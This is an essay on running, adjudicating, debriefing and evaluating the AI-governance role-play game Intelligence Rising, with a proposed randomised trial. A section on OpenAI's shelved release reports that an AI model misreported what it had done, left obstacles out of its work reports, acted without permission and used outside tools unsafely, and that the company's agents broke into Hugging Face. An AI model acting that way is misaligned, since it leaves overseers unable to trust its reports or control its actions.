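Half an hour is tight. One possible division is 13 minutes for negotiation, 3 for writing down moves, 9 for resolving them and 5 for the world update. The worked turn has 13 moves, so the facilitator would have just over 40 seconds for each one, which is manageable only if most moves need only a dice roll. Teams can help by handing in their moves in writing, with the number of dice they expect.

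A round of the unofficial version in *AGI development role-playing game* can take 40 minutes. At that pace, six rounds would fill the four hours, leaving no time for a briefing or debrief. A first-time Intelligence Rising facilitator should expect a pace closer to this and plan five turns.

The plan should also include a ten-minute break in the middle, so the facilitator can update the scores and think through any awkward secret actions. Players will use the break to negotiate anyway.

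Axios reports that games usually take four to five hours, though an abbreviated one can finish in about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and "it just doesn't work". A three-hour session with the same hour for briefing and debrief has room for only four turns, covering eight imagined years. The teams might not get far enough up the technology tree to face a decision about RTAI.

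If the game is running late, the facilitator should cut a turn and keep the debrief. Announcing the last turn before it starts helps teams finish what they are planning. The facilitator could also skip ahead two years by describing what happened, but then the players would lose the chance to respond.

### How the facilitator decides

Resolving research actions in Intelligence Rising takes fairly little judgement, because the technology tree and the dice largely determine the outcomes. Policy actions, which make up most of the decisions in the game, take much more.

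War-game designers have long argued about whether rules or an umpire's judgement should decide the result of a move. According to Epstein, umpires in the Prussian-style games of the 1820s settled each move with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many had turned to judgement because the tables were too slow. Current handbooks call the rule-bound method *rigid* adjudication and the judgement-based one *free*. In *semi-rigid* adjudication, the rules give a result that the umpire can change. In Intelligence Rising, adjudication is close to rigid for research and closer to free for policy.

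The same decision by players can have very different chances of success depending on the facilitator's beliefs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators have differed in how they resolve an attempt to nationalise a company. Suppose the American government commits five dice to taking over Alphabet. A facilitator who thinks Congress would quickly approve might require one success, which gives the government an 87% chance. One who expects a long fight in Congress and the courts might require two, which lowers the chance to 54%.

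The facilitator therefore needs to know something about AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers. Few people know all three well. Of the three senior facilitators in the 43 games, Avin has a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science, Fox in computer science and Gruetzemacher in management information systems. Their study doesn't list a degree in law or international relations for any of them, although much of the game is about treaties and threats between states. They have since had years of practice, and players with the missing expertise can help. If the group doesn't include a former diplomat or a lawyer, it would still be sensible to put one beside the facilitator.

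Epstein's test with AI referees gives some support to CSER's view that codified rules make sessions more consistent. He took 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise, kept the dice rolls fixed and had each AI judge the same actions again. On the second attempt, 3 to 6% of outcomes changed when the AI could only adjust a difficulty taken from the rulebook, compared with 14 to 16% when it set the difficulty freely.

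A six-turn game with four teams has 48 policy actions. If human facilitators varied as much as Epstein's AIs did, a facilitator who judged the same game twice would reverse about seven outcomes using free judgement, compared with one to three when starting from a rulebook. That is a big assumption, because Epstein didn't test people. His preprint also hasn't been peer reviewed, and he belongs to the project that makes the exercise. A facilitator can also be consistent but wrong. Still, writing down standard difficulties for common actions, such as passing a law or stealing a model, takes little work and is worth doing before the first session.

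For an unusual action, the facilitator can first ask the team what success would look like, so that the team can't claim afterwards that a vague threat was meant to disarm China. The facilitator should then name the main obstacle, announce the number of dice and successes needed, and let the other teams object briefly before rolling. A one-line note of the reason will help in the debrief, when participants will probably ask why an action such as sanctions failed.

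### When a session goes wrong

A session can go badly even when everyone is enthusiastic. The signs often appear in the first two turns, early enough to act on them.

Some players are overwhelmed by their options, as many were in the early structured games. The designers have since simplified the tree, which makes it easier to choose research actions but not policy actions, where players can still try almost anything. If a team is silent five minutes into a turn, or keeps asking what it is allowed to do, the facilitator can ask the team what it is most afraid will happen in the next two years. The answer usually suggests an action or two. The facilitator could also offer three concrete options, but only in the first turn, because a team that is given options every turn stops inventing its own.

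Other players don't understand their role, so they may wait for teammates to speak or use powers their character doesn't have. Some know what they want but not how to do it within the rules. In the online session, the Alphabet player wanted to work on RTAI in secret but didn't understand how secret research worked, so began it openly. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers. The facilitator had no rule ready for hiding the project once the player had assigned the talent, and said afterwards that a dice roll should have decided whether Alphabet could keep it secret.

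Role sheets and a practice secret action should prevent most of these mistakes. When one happens anyway, the facilitator can stop and ask whether the player's character would have made it. A chief executive would know how to keep a project confidential, so a player who slips up on this should be allowed to redo the move. But a chief executive could easily misjudge how China will react, so that mistake should stand.

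It is harder to know how to handle governments that only react. A facilitator can recognize them because every action they take responds to a problem from the last world update. The rules encourage this, and it is arguably realistic, so the facilitator shouldn't remove it completely.

If the government players are reactive because they are short of time, they will learn little from it. The facilitator can ask each government to use one action in the second or third turn on something that hasn't happened yet, and can point to the next level of the technology tree as a guide. The newer policy tree may also help, since it gives players policies drawn from AI governance research. Players who tried to plan ahead and still fell behind will have much more to discuss in the debrief.

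A session fails most badly when players stop believing the rulings. Players who argue with a ruling are still engaged, so it is more worrying when they shrug at results, joke about the facilitator's politics or choose actions to please the facilitator. Epstein cites the war-gaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that an adjudicator is "the dominant player" rather than an impartial controller, because everyone else has to live in the world the adjudicator describes. If players think the facilitator is biased, they will start playing against the facilitator instead of one another.

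The German armed forces' handbook, which Epstein also cites, advises umpires to rule quickly and consistently and to explain their rulings openly. When a ruling could decide the game, the facilitator can involve the players in making it. In a method that Epstein takes from the war-game designer Mouat, everyone privately estimates the chance of success, all reveal their estimates together, and the group uses the median, which a few extreme guesses can't move far. If the estimates for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan are 20, 30, 30, 40 and 90%, the group rolls dice with a 30% chance of success. Each vote takes a minute or two, so a session has time for perhaps three. Votes aren't suitable for secret actions, and teams with something to gain may exaggerate their estimates.

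When secrecy or rivalry makes a vote impractical, the organiser can appoint a *white cell*, one or more people who adjudicate and don't play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend this when players may doubt the facilitator's objectivity. If the facilitator works for the laboratory, it could ask an outsider to adjudicate, because staff may otherwise suspect that the laboratory's policies will always turn out well in the exercise.

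Players also drift away during online sessions. Gruetzemacher told Axios that people "tend to lose interest or work on emails or something". The facilitators of the 43 games also found that players were often more creative in person. If a session has to be remote, every player should have a job that the team needs each turn, such as writing down its secret action or negotiating with one particular rival. A second facilitator can track private messages so that the person telling the story doesn't miss a treaty that two teams made there.

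## Debriefing and the lessons drawn from play

When play stops, most players know only part of what happened. In the worked turn, the American team found no sign of cheating, although China had just stolen Alphabet's newest model. Without a debrief, the American players would remember China as an honest partner. In the debrief, they learn about the theft and can challenge the facilitator's version of events.

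### Running the debrief

Avin and colleagues hold the debrief as soon as the role play ends. The facilitator first reveals whatever is still hidden. Going through the secret actions turn by turn works better than listing the most dramatic ones, because players can say what they would have done if they had known. The American team could then see how little its failed check should have reassured it.

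Participants then judge how well their role did against its own goals. For example, Tencent's chief executive may have wanted profits and good relations with Beijing, and got both even though the game ended in war. Players can then see how a bad outcome may come from people who each did their job well.

The group also discusses the final state of the world and any actions or developments that surprised them. It helps if everyone writes down one surprise before anyone speaks, so that a senior colleague's reaction doesn't shape everyone else's.

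Participants also record their disagreements with a player's choice or the facilitator's ruling. An engineer might object that China would have needed months to get the stolen model running. The note should include the ruling, the objection and what the engineer expected instead, so that the facilitator can adjust the difficulty next time. Avin and colleagues consider this discussion crucial because it challenges the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge and helps participants absorb what they have learned.

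The facilitator also has to state the game's assumptions: the timeline is unusually fast, the roles set the United States against China, and one person decided how most of the policy actions turned out. This is best done before asking what the group has learned, because a player who has told the room that a race is unavoidable will find that hard to take back.

A 40-minute debrief could reasonably be split into 10 minutes for the secrets, 10 for the goals, 5 for the assumptions and 15 for surprises and disputed rulings. The facilitator should write up the notes the same day. The designers' form has space for an account of the early, middle, late and final stages of the game, and for a rating of how strongly each of eleven themes featured, such as espionage or agreements between states.

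### How the facilitators found their patterns

Most of the 43 games have no completed form, so the patterns the facilitators report depend heavily on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to make this recall systematic. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator separately listed recurring events, and the three then sorted the lists together into twelve clusters.

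The three facilitators mostly describe how common a pattern was in phrases such as "most games" or "quite a few games", without counts. Their recollections are also not independent, because they had been exchanging lessons for years. The 2024 version by Gruetzemacher and colleagues says that an independent party conducted the exercise, which is an overstatement because the interviewer is a co-author of the study.

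A pattern might appear because the real world works that way, because of who was playing, or because the rules and rulings produce it. Most of the patterns have more than one of these causes, but the mix varies considerably from one pattern to another.

### Races, and attacks by the side that is behind

When teams do their research in public, the technology companies almost always start to race. In most games, the governments compete indirectly, by funding the companies or buying their services. In a large minority, the governments compete directly, usually by taking over a company or partnering with one.

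In quite a few games, the side in second place attacks to stop the leader from reaching RTAI. For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyber operation against Alphabet's project. In a few games, players use nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres, deprived the world of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their systems quickly.

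The rules encourage much of this. Teams must use all their researchers every turn, and the victory conditions reward whoever gets ahead. The game also ends after the last turn, so a player who attacks a rival's data centres faces only a few minutes of narration instead of the years of retaliation a real president would face.

But the motive for attacking also exists outside the game. A government that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage next month has a reason to act this month. The games are therefore useful for showing why a trailing state might attack, but almost useless for estimating how often one would. The facilitators say that running the games has made them significantly more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. It would be safer to base that worry on the motive than on the number of wars in their games.

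They also noticed that building up military force was sometimes less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because armies grow in public, while teams can build cyber power in secret. This could well be true outside the game, and researchers could test it against the history of arms races.

### Theft of model weights and research secrets

In the early turns, teams use cyber power mainly to spy on one another and sabotage research. Later, it often decides the game. Often one side leads in cyber power and the other in research, so the side behind in research can catch up by stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or its training methods. Companies and governments sometimes pool their defences, but an attacker can still succeed with a lucky dice roll. Victims often do not discover until the last turns that a rival has everything they built.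 Some teams use older methods, such as bribing a laboratory's staff.

Theft takes few resources under the rules. A team can use one secret action and a few dice to get what took another team several turns of research, and it faces no penalty if nobody notices. Players' attitudes also matter, since many seem to feel that hacking breaks fewer norms than using troops.

Still, this pattern has better support from outside the game than the others. RAND's report on securing model weights treats the same danger as a practical problem for today's laboratories. Laboratory staff can reasonably conclude that a research lead is worth little if they can't protect it, but not that theft is as easy as it is in the game, where it takes a roll of 5.

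### Late and fragile agreements

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly, and players often broke those agreements. Under an optional rule, facilitators test an agreement by secretly asking each party whether it will comply or try to defect. They also tell each party how easy defection would be, given the effort the parties put into verification. Usually at least one team with a large research capacity defects.

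This procedure probably produces some of the defections. It prompts every player to consider cheating and makes cheating as simple as answering a question. A real government that wanted to break an AI treaty would have to involve engineers, officials and suppliers, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. The player also won't negotiate with these partners again in the same game world.

Avin and colleagues found in the early structured games that agreements came more easily when players were inclined to cooperate, when they started early and kept extending the agreement, or when a major accident gave them a common threat. The first condition depends on the players, but the other two could guide real diplomats. If these findings are right, a modest agreement now on reporting accidents may be more useful than an ambitious treaty drafted during a crisis.

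The facilitators have also come to believe that a good ending often requires a treaty guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments, because a state that expects RTAI to end its independence has little to lose by attacking. They admit that such a treaty would be very hard to enforce. Suppose China promised to let Western states build their own RTAI and then built it first. To trust that promise, Western states would need to inspect one of China's most secret projects beforehand. Readers can assess this argument without knowing about the games.

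### Slow, reactive governments

Global stability starts at 7 out of 10, and in the facilitators' example, neglected concerns and hostile actions lower it to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Some government players are still working on misinformation when the companies are automating large numbers of jobs or approaching RTAI. In a few games, AI becomes the deciding issue in an American presidential election, but only near the end.

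Governments fall behind companies in the game largely because the rules make that the default. A group that sees this happen has therefore learned what the designers believe about regulation. The designers may be right, but the game isn't further evidence for their view.

The players' behaviour within those rules is more interesting. They can see what is coming on the technology tree, yet most government teams still spend their actions on the previous problem. Sometimes a team acts firmly on safety early and then loses interest, though nothing in the published rules requires that. The same can happen to any policy once news coverage fades. A doctoral student who has watched a team forget its safety programme may take more interest in how real programmes keep their funding.

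Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several smaller patterns, which also have mixed causes.

| Pattern | What happened in the games | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| National blocs | The Chinese government and Tencent often planned as one team, without being told to | Each company has a home government among the teams, and players have fixed ideas about China |
| Taiwan | In about a third of the most recent games, China seized the island's chip factories | The world's real dependence on Taiwanese chips |
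| Chip shortages | Disrupted supplies slowed AI progress but didn't stop it | The facilitator decides how large the slowdown is |
| Autonomous weapons | American companies sometimes refused to build them, and often agreed in return for favours | The technology tree includes the weapons, and governments need the companies' researchers |
| Hoarding | Every team tried to recruit more researchers | More researchers mean more dice |

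### Why nobody delays at the end

The last decision in the game is whether to deploy RTAI, and the most striking result is that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to wait. Many of the players already knew about AI risk, and those playing companies had often spent earlier turns telling governments how important safety was.

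Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that games often ended better when players paused AI development before reaching AGI or CAIS. The two findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. Several teams can pause development together before any system is ready, whereas a team deciding whether to delay deployment already has a finished system and suspects that a rival is about to finish another.

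Suppose a team's system has a 0.7 chance of being safe now and would have a 0.9 chance after another turn of testing. Let *p* be the chance that a rival deploys first during that turn, with a system that has a 0.7 chance of being safe, and assume that only the first deployment matters. If the team thinks a rival's victory is worth nothing, deploying now is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − *p*), so waiting is better only if *p* is below 2/9, or about 22%.

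If the team only cares whether the first system is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − *p*) + 0.7 × *p*, or 0.9 − 0.2*p*, which is more than 0.7 unless the rival is certain to deploy. So a team should wait if it is willing to lose to a safe rival, and should usually hurry otherwise. If all the teams keep to a joint pause, *p* falls to zero, and even a team unwilling to lose does better by waiting.

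Without a shared victory, the rules push teams to hurry. The choice of whether to deploy also tends to come on the final turn, when teams that wait may not get another chance. After four hours, most players probably want to see how the story ends, and a bad ending won't cause any real lawsuits, protest resignations or deaths.

The evidence for earlier pauses has weaknesses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games included a pause, and they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Groups that paused may have been more cooperative in general, which would have improved their endings anyway. The facilitator also narrated those endings, and a facilitator who thinks pausing is wise may have been kinder to groups that paused.

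The online game with the research treaty seems to contradict the main finding, because China tested its system for years before deploying it. That game may not be among the 43, or the facilitators may not count planned testing as a delay. Either way, the game suggests that players can be patient when they aren't afraid of losing the race.

### Western players and their Chinese leaders

The facilitators describe China in these games as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety. When China won the race, the players had often reduced the risk from the AI itself as far as they could. Over the years, the facilitators have become more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states.

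The games seem a poor basis for that change of mind, since mostly Western players decided what China did. The facilitators report that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that confidence in a role didn't clearly make the portrayal more accurate. The careful Chinese government in these games shows how Westerners who worry about AI imagine a competent state, and the real Chinese government may be quite different.

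The rules also help make China look consistent, since only the American team faces elections. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, but how disruptive depended on how players portrayed the new president. A group with different politics might have portrayed that president differently. Still, Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that this was "exactly what we're seeing right now". But the players and facilitators follow the news, so the game resembles real events partly because the news influences how they play and run it.

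### Facilitators who designed the game

The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the study of it. They acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. For example, when the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. The study then lists the greater ease of nationalisation in China as a recurring pattern. This is a reasonable belief, but the facilitators had built it into the game before they reported it as a finding.

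A game could reinforce any view its facilitator already holds. A facilitator who expects treaties to fail may make verification hard in the game, see more treaties fail and become more convinced. A record of disagreements from the debrief offers some protection, if someone other than the facilitator reads it. Comparing the results with those of games that other teams designed and ran would be a much stronger check.

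### Does the game persuade rather than teach?

The designers have a fairly clear idea beforehand of what they would like players to believe, and a sceptic could draw a good objection from their own papers. The designers deliberately made technical progress faster than their median estimates, so that participants would conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. They want to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and they report that players' beliefs can change a great deal. Gruetzemacher told Axios he would like members of the Trump administration to play, to help them realise that AI development needs some sort of coordination.

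Every teacher has some idea of the lesson students should draw, but students can check a reading against other sources, whereas in a game the facilitator invents the evidence. A player who hears in the world update that unemployment has reached 30% has to accept the figure and respond to it.

The race framing raises a more serious problem. If a laboratory's researchers play once and see every team race and the only treaty collapse, they could decide that restraint is naive and that their company should go faster, which is nearly the opposite of what the designers want. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports a similar argument from some opponents of an AI slowdown, who expect restrictions on research to let China outpace the United States. An exercise that starts from a contest between those two countries gives players little reason to question that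 argument.

The designers first reply that they disclose the fast timeline in every debrief. This is honest, and more than many games offer, but a few minutes of caveats may not undo four hours of vivid experience. The timeline is also the only thing Avin and colleagues say they always stress, and players need the same warning about the race.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also reply that, to their chagrin, the sped-up progress in the game was surprisingly accurate up to 2024. They point out that experts and professional forecasters had underestimated progress over the same period.

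Later events support them further. The technology tree includes automated discovery of software flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can now exploit such flaws. In a company test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI also rates the new model "High" for its ability to help improve AI systems.

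This is a good answer to anyone who calls the timeline absurd, but a weaker one to the objection about persuasion. The designers judged the accuracy of their own prediction and haven't published a comparison for each level of the tree. Being right about the lower levels doesn't show that RTAI will arrive within the game's ten to fourteen years, and it isn't evidence about whether states will attack each other over it. A true belief can also come from a poor source. Someone who expects fast progress only because a facilitator described it has no way to notice if progress slows.

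On the race, the designers can point out that their best endings come from cooperation and that they tell readers AI has no predetermined path. They also believe players leave less sure about the future than when they arrived, which would be unlikely if the exercise were propaganda. But this is the facilitators' impression from talking to players, and only a survey could confirm it.

The objection is strongest against a single session with a short debrief and no further teaching. Organisers can weaken it with little effort by stating the assumptions before play as well as afterwards, and by asking each player in the debrief to name one result that a different rule would have changed. If there is time for a second game, a version with slower progress or a shared victory would let players see how much the race depends on the set-up.

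### OpenAI's shelved release

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The company had planned to release the model in October. Its decision looks like the one every team in the games refused to make.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held the model back because it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks, so OpenAI gave up an improvement by not releasing it.

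OpenAI had already slowed down twice that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company paused some work on its models in August, days after its rival Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra by some weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards for release.

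These decisions show that a leading company can hold back a model over safety while it faces a strong competitor, so a player who says no real company would ever do this is wrong. The absence of delays in the 43 games therefore can't be treated as a general rule about how AI companies behave before a release.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that the finding about RTAI is wrong. The model wasn't going to transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and no competitor could have won the AI race outright in the weeks that OpenAI lost. The company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. It was also under unusual scrutiny. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A team in the last turn of Intelligence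 Rising has far more to gain by deploying and doesn't answer to anyone outside the game.

Later events fit the game's picture of competition better. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers. According to Infobae, OpenAI found in its own tests that the new model left obstacles out of reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The company said it was investigating why. This resembles the honesty problem in the shelved model, though the public reports don't show whether it is as serious.

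One case is also weak evidence of how often companies choose caution. Mint calls it rare for a major developer to abandon a release for safety reasons, and releases that went ahead despite internal doubts are much less likely to make the news. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI decided differently because of a scenario exercise.

The case does reveal a flaw in how the game handles delay. OpenAI's customers waited 50 days between the announcement and the next model, about 7% of a two-year turn, and the game has no delay that short. A team that waits gives up a whole turn, or the rest of the game if it is the last turn, so the players who refused to wait may have been rejecting a much bigger sacrifice than the one OpenAI faced. A facilitator could offer a few months of extra testing within the same turn and roll a die to decide whether a rival deploys first.

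## Testing whether the training worked

Whether an exercise has worked depends on what the organiser wanted it to change. At the least, participants should enjoy it. They might also leave with different beliefs, such as that laboratories are easier to steal from than they had thought. A new belief can be wrong, so the organiser should also find out whether participants know more or have better judgement. A laboratory will care most about whether participants act differently at work afterwards, which is the hardest outcome to observe.

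A good result on one of these is little evidence of a good result on the others. A session that ends in a spectacular nuclear war may get excellent ratings and leave players with a false idea of how likely such a war is. A dull session would get lower ratings, but it might prompt one researcher to ask, before the next release, how competitors will respond to it.

### The evaluation of Intelligence Rising

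CSER lists three methods of evaluation: surveys of players before and after the session, observation during play, and an assessment by the facilitator. The surveys could test two of the game's stated functions. An organiser can check whether RTAI has come to feel more plausible by asking players in both surveys how likely they think it is by 2040. To check whether players have learned anything from research on AI governance, the organiser needs questions with right answers, such as what an export control does.

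Surveys before and after the game have a serious weakness if only the players take them. If players think RTAI is more likely after a four-hour game, they may have changed their minds because of the game itself or because they spent four hours thinking about AI. They may also give the answer they think the organisers want. Observers don't have to rely on players' answers, because they can note whether a team demands inspections before it signs a treaty. But this only shows how people behave during the game, and they may forget the inspections by the following week.

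None of these evaluations seems to be public. On an undated page, CSER promises a series of academic papers "shortly". In Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), the trustees write that they have not yet formally published what they learned from impact evaluations going back to 2019. They mention a paper in preparation that would cover every outcome except enjoyment: how well the game communicates catastrophic risks from AI, and how it affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour.

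It is probably the study by Mani, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher that Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited in 2024 as forthcoming. In the journal version of February 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still called the participant evaluations forthcoming work, although they wrote that the team had already done them. Web searches find no published version, though the study may have come out under another title. For now, outsiders can't tell whether players' answers changed, by how much, or how many players replied.

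The delay isn't evidence of bad results, because the game has changed a great deal since 2019 and answers from online, board and free-form sessions would be hard to combine. Still, the team could publish the questions and raw averages without waiting for a full paper. The trustees also planned to bring in outside experts to set up an evaluation process, which would help because the designers have so far been judging their own game.

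It isn't clear how many people have played. The trustees estimate about 150 participants between November 2022 and April 2024, based on 19 recorded games with an average of eight players. An essay from Google DeepMind, republished by The Living Library, gives a total of more than 250. The 43 games in the facilitators' study would have involved roughly 400 to 760 people at the usual group sizes. These figures may cover different periods and versions. An evaluator needs the right total to interpret survey results. Sixty replies would be informative if 70 people had played, but much less so if 700 had, because enthusiasts are probably more likely to reply.

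### What the facilitators noticed

The study of the 43 games doesn't fill the gap, because it examines only what the three facilitators learned, not what the players learned. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set out to answer three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recur, and how the facilitators' own views have changed. They had forms for only 17 games, so they relied mainly on what the facilitators remembered in a structured exercise led by Saeri, the fourth author.

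The facilitators think that players' beliefs can change a great deal and that players leave less sure about the future, but they offer these views only as impressions. They may best remember the players who talked most in the debrief.

An organiser could check the second impression in ten minutes by asking each player, before and after play, for a range of years in which they are 80% confident that RTAI will arrive. A player who moves from 2035–2045 to 2030–2060 has become less sure, while one who moves from the same range to 2029–2032 has become more alarmed and more confident, as a critic who calls the game persuasion would expect. Averaging the players' best guesses could hide this difference.

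Comparing formats would be just as easy. The game's creators told Axios that the board game gives more instructive results than the online version. The team could ask players of both versions the same questions to see whether the board game also teaches players more.

### Players' own accounts

Soon after the online game with the research treaty, three players and the facilitator wrote that they had enjoyed it and recommended it to others. The game gave the American player, who regretted letting Alphabet break the treaty, their first gut feeling for how a few minutes of confusion could lead to disaster. This is close to what the designers hope players will feel.

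The player in charge of China drew a quite different lesson, that governments which hide their intentions and build power in secret can beat governments that are open about their good intentions. This could be true, but a laboratory employee who acted on it might become more secretive. The player also doubted their own portrayal of China, guessing that real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home than about influence abroad.

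One session made one player regret abandoning cooperation and showed another how well deception can work. If organisers asked only whether the game had changed players' thinking, they would count both as successes. They should ask players to describe in their own words what they now believe, and have someone read the answers.

Adler's account of the *AI 2027* exercise also describes a change of mind, as its title makes clear, though he was already worried about the race to AGI. People who publish accounts of a game are unlikely to be typical players. The players who wrote about the online session also did so too early to know whether it would affect their work.

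A documentary may offer testimony from more senior players. Technology Strategy Roleplay pledged up to £200,000 towards a film about its approach and helped to design and adjudicate games for it. This is probably *Intelligence Rising*, which premiered in 2026. If so, Warner's game is more closely related to the Cambridge one than the film's credits suggest. Any testimony in the film would be selective, because editors look for striking moments and are unlikely to include a player who learned nothing.

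### Surveys from other AI exercises

Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences has published survey results from the pilot of a megagame, a role play with several teams in one room. About half of the players agreed that the pilot had made them more aware of environmental risks and of other people's perspectives, and helped them understand how complex the ethics of AI is. Most of the other players were neutral. Players agreed less with these statements than with others in the survey. The organisers concluded that the pilot wasn't enough to achieve all their learning objectives.

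The players' comments suggest why. Several hadn't understood their goals or what they could do to reach them, especially at the start, and many complained that there was too much text. In December 2024, Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a full three-hour version, "Age of Intelligence", for thirty students and staff. Five teams represented major powers and technology companies, while an environmental activist and an investigative journalist caused problems for them.

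The pilot survey is unusually frank, but it measured only whether players thought they had learned something. A student can sincerely agree that a game improved their understanding and still fail a test on the subject.

*["GenAI Defaults to Bias!"]* is a poor guide to governance training, but its designers did test knowledge.

*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a game about how image generators behave, played in six seven-minute rounds. Each player answered seven open questions before and after the game, such as how these systems represent social and cultural elements. The researchers scored accurate answers 1, answers that showed no clear understanding 0, and flawed answers −1. They call the evidence preliminary.

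Their scale would suit a governance exercise because it scores a mistaken belief lower than no belief. A player who arrives knowing nothing about stolen models and leaves certain that a thief can use one immediately would go from 0 to −1, but might report on a satisfaction form that they had learned a lot.

Researchers in computing, a neighbouring field, seldom set out to measure what participants learn from scenarios. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore future technologies. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to collect people's needs and values. Ten papers aimed to provoke ethical reflection, but measuring learning wasn't among the five main aims. The review's search terms included "speculative design" but not "role play" or "war game", so it may have missed some relevant exercises.

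One study in the review suggests that company paperwork is an unreliable measure of conduct. Its participants filled in model cards, documents that describe an AI model and how it performs. The cards prompted them to discuss the ethics of their development decisions, but they wrote down only the decisions they considered ethical. A laboratory that counted the concerns in its files would miss many of the conversations an exercise might have started.

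### A trial with doctoral students

A randomised trial could measure what an exercise adds to reading. It would split doctoral students in AI into two equal halves and give each half six hours of training. One half would read for two hours and spend four on the exercise and debrief. The other half would read for longer, then discuss the texts in groups of ten and draft a policy proposal, because silent reading alone would be too weak a comparison.

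Students have to be assigned at random to the game or the reading groups. If they chose for themselves, those who already cared about AI governance would probably pick the game, and they would do better on the tests whether or not they played. Students in the reading groups could play after the final test, which should make them more willing to accept their assignment.

Everyone would take the tests on the day of the training and again six months later. In a trial reported by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, a game about romance scams still had a significant effect after four weeks and didn't make players more suspicious of genuine messages. A trial of an AI exercise should also check for excessive suspicion, because a student who expects every new model to cause a catastrophe hasn't become a better judge of risk.

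Forecasting questions can test whether the training worked. Students would estimate the probability that each of about thirty events will happen within six months, such as a government restricting exports of a particular chip. The researchers would score each answer by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An estimate of 80% would score 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. At six months, students would answer a new set of questions.

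If the questions all concern dramatic events and the six months turn out to be dramatic, students whom the game has alarmed will look wise. The list should therefore include plenty of events that probably won't happen. It should also include questions about how one party will react to another, since that is what role play is supposed to teach.

The policy case tests judgement more directly. Each student would have 45 minutes to advise, say, a hospital regulator whose main AI supplier has just been bought by a foreign competitor. Two experts would mark each answer without knowing which training the student had. They would give credit for identifying who will respond and how, what the regulator doesn't know, and which steps it could reverse later. The case shouldn't resemble anything in the game, or the players would have an unfair advantage. Someone should also remove any mention of the game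 from the answers before the experts mark them.

In a trial of students, later choices are the closest available measure of how they would behave at work. After six months, the researchers could offer everyone a free place on either a governance workshop or a technical course of the same length, and record which they choose. They could also count how many students have taken a governance module or added a section on misuse to a paper. These records are more reliable than asking students whether the training influenced them, but a student who picks the workshop may simply have enjoyed the exercise.

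The researchers should name one main result before they start, and the policy case at six months would be my choice.

The two tests, each taken twice, and the choice between workshop and course already give five comparisons. Even if the exercise had no effect, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one comparison looked significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the comparisons were independent.

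### How many students the trial needs

Suppose the exercise raises scores on the policy case by half a standard deviation. If marks have a standard deviation of 12, that is 6 marks, enough to put the average player ahead of about 69% of the readers. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that a trial would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times in five. With a 5% significance level, the number of students needed in each arm is approximately

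2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data makes it 64.

This formula assumes that students' scores are independent, but students who play together share a facilitator, a story and an ending. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike this makes their scores. A value of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in scores comes from differences between groups. At that value, groups of ten require 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many students. The 64 students per arm become about 93, which rounds up to ten groups per arm, or 200 students in total.

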